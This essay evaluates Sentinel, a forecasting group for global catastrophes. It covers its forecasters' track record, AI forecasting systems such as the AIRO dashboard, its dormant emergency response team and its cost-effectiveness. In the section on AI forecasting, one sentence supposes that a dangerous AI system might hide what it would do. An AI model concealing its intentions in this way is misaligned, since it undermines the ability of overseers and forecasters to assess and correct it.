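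One mistake about the speed of AI progress would produce most of these errors, so they are less independent than they look. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. But the finding matters for Sentinel because at least three of its forecasters are superforecasters. People mostly earn that title on questions about politics and economics that resolve within months, and there is little evidence that the skill extends to technical subjects or long horizons. Starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting cautiously usually works for short-range political questions, but it can lead a forecaster to keep underestimating a technology that is speeding up.

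Superforecasters can learn, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did. The record of Sentinel's Tolga Bilge is harder to judge. In 2025, Bilge and other forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the models behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, and concluded that AI would take longer to outperform the best human programmers than the scenario predicted. Todd estimates that events have since moved 70% to 90% as fast as in AI 2027, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It also means that FutureSearch was right to expect slower progress, though its forecast may yet prove much too slow.

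Sentinel focuses on the next few weeks and revises its views every Monday, which limits how long it can be wrong about a new AI model. But some of its short-range forecasts also depend on the pace of AI progress. A forecaster who underestimates how quickly hacking models will improve will give too low a chance of a huge cyberattack within a year. Sur and Sempere have said that the team could use deeper expertise in AI, China's military and pandemics, and have proposed paying outside experts about $2,000 a month.

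### Can AI do the forecasting?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least in contests. One matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems had taken the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before.

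Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. In spring 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

Given these results, if Sentinel's forecasters are about as good as other superforecasters, an AI system could probably produce many of the numbers in the brief just as accurately. It could also answer hundreds of questions a day, whereas the brief for late June had six.

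The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), an online dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate the chance of various disasters. At launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The dashboard shows each model's forecast and the median of the four. AIRO defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, which is hundreds of times the million deaths that Sentinel's software looks for. AIRO also tracks smaller disasters, including epidemics and cyberattacks, by the deaths, illness and economic damage they cause.

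The institute put similar questions to a panel of human experts in May and June 2026. The AI models were more pessimistic:

| Chance of a global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, according to AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI, according to experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause, according to AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| From any cause, according to experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |

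AIRO also estimates how faster AI progress would change the risk. Each model forecasts the best AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, then estimates the risk again assuming faster progress than expected. When the assumed score was one the models had given a 25% chance of being exceeded, their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. That would raise an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

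Because AIRO repeats the same questions, it can show a danger growing over time. Sentinel changes most of its questions from week to week, so its readers can rarely see such trends. Repeating a small set of questions every month would fix this, whether people or AI answered them.

The contests support AIRO's numbers less than they may appear to. They test AI systems on questions that resolve soon, and often enough for skill to show up in the average. AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 12 months is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, and no feasible number of years would show whether one in 1,000 was closer. The four models' forecasts for 2050 also differ widely, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The models may share mistakes too, since companies train them on much of the same material. It also seems unwise to rely on AI systems alone for the estimate if the danger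 is an AI system that hides what it would do.

None of this makes the human forecasters' small probabilities any more reliable. Sentinel's have no better test behind them.

The contests don't test the choice of questions. On ForecastBench and Metaculus, competitors receive questions that already have a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Sentinel starts with the news, and somebody has to notice that a fungus in South America or a restricted AI release might matter, then write a question that captures the concern. The forecast on federal regulation shows how easily that last step can go wrong. An AI system with perfect foresight would have answered 0% to the strict question, and a reader might have wrongly concluded that the government would not interfere with AI releases.

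AI may also prove good at drafting questions. Language models already select the news that Sentinel's forecasters see, and drafting questions would be a small step from there. Sur and Sempere expect AI to take on more of the work, and they want the forecasters to spend less time following events and more time deciding what the software should monitor.

Sentinel is well placed to test how well AI can choose questions to forecast. Each week, before the forecasters meet, it could have an AI system write a list of questions from the same news, then publish both lists. Six months later, people who didn't know who had written each list could judge which questions had mattered.

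## Can its warnings be acted on, and are they worth the cost?

A warning reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Sentinel's founders expected governments to be slow in a crisis, and they worried that no organisation would feel responsible for some new threats, so they wanted their own people who could act.

### The emergency response team

Sentinel's *Emergency response team*, a recruitment page from 2024, describes the ideal reservist as capable, independent and able to drop everything. It calls such people "capable strays", since someone with a good job at Google has more money and prestige but can't easily leave for a crisis. Foreign languages, a wide network and willingness to travel were also welcome. By August 2024 the team had ten members. According to Sentinel's 2024 funding memo, they included Gavin Leech, both founders, a biosecurity researcher and a product manager who had worked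 on a handbook of technology for the pandemic. In quiet times, members would do occasional exercises and tell colleagues on their other projects that an emergency would come first.

The foresight team would alert the reservists first and then the public. Sentinel's 2024 homepage gave examples of events that might escalate, including North Korean missile tests and Sam Altman's joke that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. Unlike Zhang's proposal, it gave no probability threshold for an alert.

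If a suitable organisation existed, the reservists would try to get it to act sooner by reaching its decision-makers. Otherwise, they would do as much of the work as they could until someone better suited took over. Sentinel's examples include flying people out of Ukraine before the draft began and helping to start plans to turn wood into food if something blocked out the sun.

In the memo's most detailed scenario, someone uses AI to persuade people on a huge scale, perhaps to make them flee a city as a distraction. If the forecasters noticed small trials of this, the reservists would try to trace the servers, identify the AI model and work out the final target. They might also pay engineers to build a tool that detects the messages. These are reasonable ideas, but social networks and AI companies hold most of the data needed, so the reservists' main job would probably be persuading those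 companies to investigate.

### What happened when Sentinel called on it

Sentinel has described one activation, in 2024, when Iran struck Israel. The forecasters had warning a week before and again the day before. Sempere writes that part of the team convened during and after the strikes. They learned how to gather faster next time but took no action.

Ten volunteers could probably have done little about an attack by one state on another, so the lack of action doesn't count much against Sentinel. It is more worrying that the team had a week's warning but didn't meet until the attack was under way. In an update on Manifund, Sempere called the episode a trial run and admitted feeling much better about Sentinel's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than about its ability to do anything about one.

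That autumn a commenter called ampdot, who had been asked to stand by for such teams before, asked what protocols Sentinel had. Sur replied under Sempere's appeal that there were no operational documents yet, only the weekly minutes and a Slack workspace for alerts and coordination. In the cheapest version of the 2024 budget, $50,000 of about $346,000 would have gone to emergency response. With this money, the founders hoped to recruit 20 new reservists and produce three reports on real interventions. Sentinel does not seem to have published any such reports.

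In 2025 the founders cut back on emergency response because money was short. By mid-2026, the "somewhat inactive" team on Sentinel's website had nine members, seven of them from 2024.

### The plan to revive it

In November 2025, Sur and Sempere proposed rebuilding the team because they had come to see a hand-picked reserve as too limiting. The new version would let anyone sign up for alerts and say what skills, resources and contacts they could offer.

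| Item | Cost | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Alert system | $130,000 | Development and a year of alerts by text, phone call, email and messaging apps |
| Head of emergency response | $150,000 a year | Writing crisis plans, running exercises and agreeing terms with partners in advance |
| Emergency fund | $100,000 | Travel, equipment, gene sequencing or contractors, with money available within 24 hours |
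| Three drills | $45,000 | Practice on smaller problems, with payment for participants |

There is no sign that anyone has since funded any of this, and the head position was presumably still vacant in mid-2026. The latest donations in Sempere's Manifund ledger are $2,000, $705 and $100. A private donor may have given more, but Sentinel does not seem to have announced an alert system, a fund or a drill.

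The whole plan costs more than Sentinel was spending in a year on everything else. A single $15,000 drill would do more than any other item to show whether the rest is worth buying. If volunteers could do nothing useful about a small flood or a local outbreak with a week's notice, a full-time head and faster text messaging would probably not help much.

### Does VaccinateCA show that private groups can act on a forecast?

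The founders' favourite evidence for the response team is VaccinateCA, whose volunteers, mostly from the technology industry, phoned pharmacies and collected social media posts from county health departments to find out who had Covid vaccine. The founders say unused doses had been thrown away at the end of the day. Sentinel says that within days the volunteers had more complete and accurate information than the official sources. The volunteers later expanded from California to the whole country and worked with Google.

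This is good evidence that a small group can sometimes move faster than a government. But by then everyone knew about the pandemic and millions of people were looking for a vaccine, so the volunteers did not have to convince anyone that the problem was real. They could also check by phone whether a pharmacy had doses. A team acting on a 10% chance of war has neither advantage, and it has to ask people to spend money or leave home over something that probably won't happen. World Central Kitchen, another of Sentinel's models, has the same limitation as evidence, because it served nearly 4 million meals in Puerto Rico after Hurricane María had hit.

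The memo's third model, the German doctor Winfried Stöcker, is more disputed. In March 2020 he developed a Covid vaccine in his own laboratory and tried it on himself, then on family and employees. He decided that double-blind trials would take too long and organised a vaccination drive at an airport, which the police stopped. The founders think his vaccine was probably worth using, though they allow that it may have been inferior and that his side of the story is easier to find. The authorities may have been wrong about this vaccine, but they could hardly let every confident doctor skip the trials. A response team that acts on its own forecasts will meet similar resistance, and some of it will be justified.

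A better precedent is *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay by Jacob Falkovich that Sur and Sempere also cite. In their account, Falkovich mainly wanted to give readers permission to take Covid seriously when doing so still seemed odd. He acted on an early warning at almost no financial cost, though he risked his reputation. To do the same, Sentinel would need its readers' trust more than it would need reservists.

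### What famine warnings can teach

Sentinel's website also names the Famine Early Warning Systems Network as an inspiration. Humanitarian agencies have decades of experience with warnings that nobody acted on. The paper *Early warning, late response (again)* covers the 2011 famine in Somalia, which struck despite early warnings.

*The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, 2026) traces how the field tried to get warnings acted on. Forecasts improved, but poor communication, weak local capacity, and a lack of money and political will still kept warnings from reliably leading to action. Agencies responded with "anticipatory action", in which they decide in advance which forecast will trigger help, what the help will be and who will pay for it. For example, if the forecast for a river crosses the agreed level, families on the flood plain might receive cash before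 the water arrives, without anyone having to hold a meeting or launch an appeal.

The review reports evidence that such schemes can improve food security and protect people's property and livelihoods, though they work less well in wars and in places with little data. The UNICEF Venture Fund says that a warning within 24 hours of a hazard can cut the damage by around 30%. That figure is for weather and climate hazards in general, and it probably depends on people knowing what to do when warned.

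Sentinel could copy part of this. Its emergency fund would be a small version of money arranged in advance, but under the November 2025 plan Sentinel would use its judgement at the time instead of a preset trigger. For recurring dangers, such as a new flu strain spreading between people, the founders could write down now what probability would release the money and what it would buy. Agencies can learn where to set a trigger for floods and droughts because these happen often, but the threats Sentinel most wants to catch may never have happened before. Nobody can write a detailed plan for those, so the best available preparation is probably some cash and a list of people who can be reached quickly.

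### When is a warning worth acting on?

Acting on a warning is worth the cost when the probability of the event, multiplied by the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds that cost. If nothing can reduce the harm from a disaster, even a 50% chance of it doesn't justify spending money on preparation, but a 3% chance may be enough when preparation is cheap and would reduce the harm.

In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) published seven forecasters' estimates of the chance that various causes would each kill over a million people in at least one of the next ten years. They gave 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic, 21% for something not on their list and 10% for AI. The forecasters' answers for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. If the pandemic risk is spread evenly over the ten years, it is about 0.2% a month.

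The rest of this example uses invented numbers. A charity could spend $50,000 now on preparations that would save it $2 million in a pandemic. It would break even if the chance of a pandemic were 2.5%. In an ordinary month the expected saving is only about $4,000, so the charity should wait. If Sentinel reports a 5% chance, the expected saving rises to $100,000, twice the cost, and the charity should prepare, even though no pandemic will follow 19 out of 20 such warnings.

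But if the true probability was 1%, the charity has spent $50,000 for an expected saving of $20,000. The decision to act can therefore depend on whether the probability is 1% or 5%, and Sentinel's published accuracy score is almost no help in judging whether it can tell the two apart.

False alarms have another cost, because people stop listening. Suppose that 1,000 readers act on Sentinel's first alarm, and that each false alarm makes a tenth of those still listening give up:

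| Probability at which Sentinel raises the alarm | Average number of false alarms before a real one | Readers who still act after that many |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 135 |
| 10% | 9 | 387 |
| 20% | 4 | 656 |

With a higher threshold, Sentinel would keep more of its audience, but it would not warn of any catastrophe whose estimated probability stayed below 20%. Publishing the probability, as the weekly brief does, partly solves this because readers can choose when to act. The charity can act at 2.5% while someone with more expensive preparations waits for 30%. Readers may still lose patience after ten warnings that come to nothing, even if every probability was right.

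### Should Sentinel stick to forecasting?

Some early sceptics told the founders to concentrate on foresight and leave the response to others. In the memo, Sur and Sempere concede that the response arm is unproven and say they want to test it. They argue that a team attached to the forecasters can start sooner, and that one day may matter a great deal if the losses are large enough. They also expect talented independents to do better than states or emergency professionals, because states are slow and the professionals may be too used to earthquakes and volcanoes to take a speculative threat seriously. They add that the forecasters could keep recruiting people with skills suited to whichever risk was growing.

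Donors disagreed about the response team. Commenting on Sempere's appeal, JS Denain called it a riskier bet that made sense because people in those circles tend to analyze too much and act too little. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI was more cautious about the team but willing to bet on Sempere. Published criticism seldom goes further, and most of it comes from people who were donating to Sentinel.

The sceptics have the stronger case so far. The speed argument is sound in principle, but in the Iran case the attached team did not start before the event. War is also at the top of Samotsvety's list, and it is the risk volunteers can do least about. Even without a standing team, Sentinel could do more than publish its newsletter. It could prepare a list of officials, scientists and journalists for each major risk and agree with them beforehand on when to call. This would cost little, and it is close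 to what the founders already planned for cases where a suitable organisation exists.

Saul Munn, a supporter who posted the memo on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2024, thought Sentinel one of the best uses of additional money for forecasting. Munn also listed the questions most likely to change that view, roughly in order of importance:

- whether other concerns, such as very fast AI progress or animal suffering, matter so much more that Sentinel hardly counts
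- whether Sentinel can grow
- whether it can prevent or soften a catastrophe that it has forecast
- whether it can forecast one in the first place
- how likely the catastrophes are that it could do something about

Munn put mitigation above forecasting, and the two years since have given little reason to change that order.

### Has a brief changed anyone's decision?

No reader seems to have publicly described a decision that a brief changed. Denain, who came closest to addressing the question, said that all the value so far had come from learning interesting things, not from deciding differently. Denain did expect to hear from Sentinel before other sources if bird flu became bad enough to require action. A few people and organisations have asked for crisis alerts, so they at least expect to use them. Readers have told Sempere that Samotsvety's nuclear forecasts, made before Sentinel existed,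 helped them decide something.

This is weak evidence against Sentinel, because most weeks contain no catastrophe to prepare for and people who act on private advice rarely write about it. But Sentinel could survey its subscribers every year about whether they have acted on its warnings. The survey would take an afternoon to write, and donors would learn more from even five concrete examples than from a list of the famous places where its readers work.

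### Is it worth the money?

Sur and Sempere estimate that a fully funded Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The central estimate is equivalent to about a one in 2,900 chance that Sentinel prevents an existential catastrophe. On a budget of about $1.6 million, that is roughly 2.2 basis points per million dollars.

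They compare this with a threshold of 0.05 basis points of risk removed per million dollars. The threshold assumes the world has $20 billion to spend against a 10% existential risk, or $20 million for each basis point. If every project did at least that well, spending all the money would remove all the risk. Sentinel's central estimate is about 44 times the threshold, and the bottom of its range is about five times the threshold.

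Those are large margins, but the estimate depends on several quantities that nobody has measured. It can be broken into parts, again with invented numbers. Suppose that half of the 10% risk comes from disasters that would give visible signs in the weeks beforehand, that Sentinel has a 10% chance of spotting those signs usefully earlier than anyone else, and that an earlier warning has a 7% chance of preventing the disaster. Multiplying these gives a risk reduction of 3.5 basis points. If one of the guesses is ten times too high, Sentinel still beats the threshold by a factor of about four, but if two are, it falls well below the threshold. Errors of that size are easy to make here, and the 7% seems especially generous because Sentinel's response team has never taken an action.

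The time period also matters, because the $1.6 million is roughly one year's budget. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over 20 years, each year carries 50 basis points, and averting 3.5 of them would mean removing 7% of that year's existential risk. That is a lot to expect of a few part-time forecasters, some software and a reserve of volunteers. Some of the benefit might come later, as Sentinel's reputation grows, but those years would need funding too.

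The founders say their estimate may be too low because it leaves out what others could learn from the experiment and the general value of understanding the news, and that it may be too high because they made it themselves. It also assumes full funding, including $425,000 for emergency response. Sentinel now has forecasters but little capacity to respond to emergencies, and the founders think a big part of its impact depends on how people use its forecasts in a catastrophe, so the estimate can't simply be applied to the current organisation.

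The effect of an additional dollar could differ from the average, even if the average is correct. If the version costing $300,000 a year already provides 3 of the 3.5 basis points, the other $1.3 million would buy only half a basis point, or about 0.4 per million dollars, which is less than a fifth of the average. If the warnings instead lack someone to act on them, a dollar spent on filling that role could achieve more than the average. A donor also has to consider what else the money could buy, including very cheap AI forecasts.

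Sentinel spends $300,000 a year, or about $76 per subscriber. Munn was willing to pay at least $5 a week for the brief, or $260 a year. If 30% of subscribers valued it that highly, Sentinel would be worth its cost as a news service, even if it never prevented a catastrophe.
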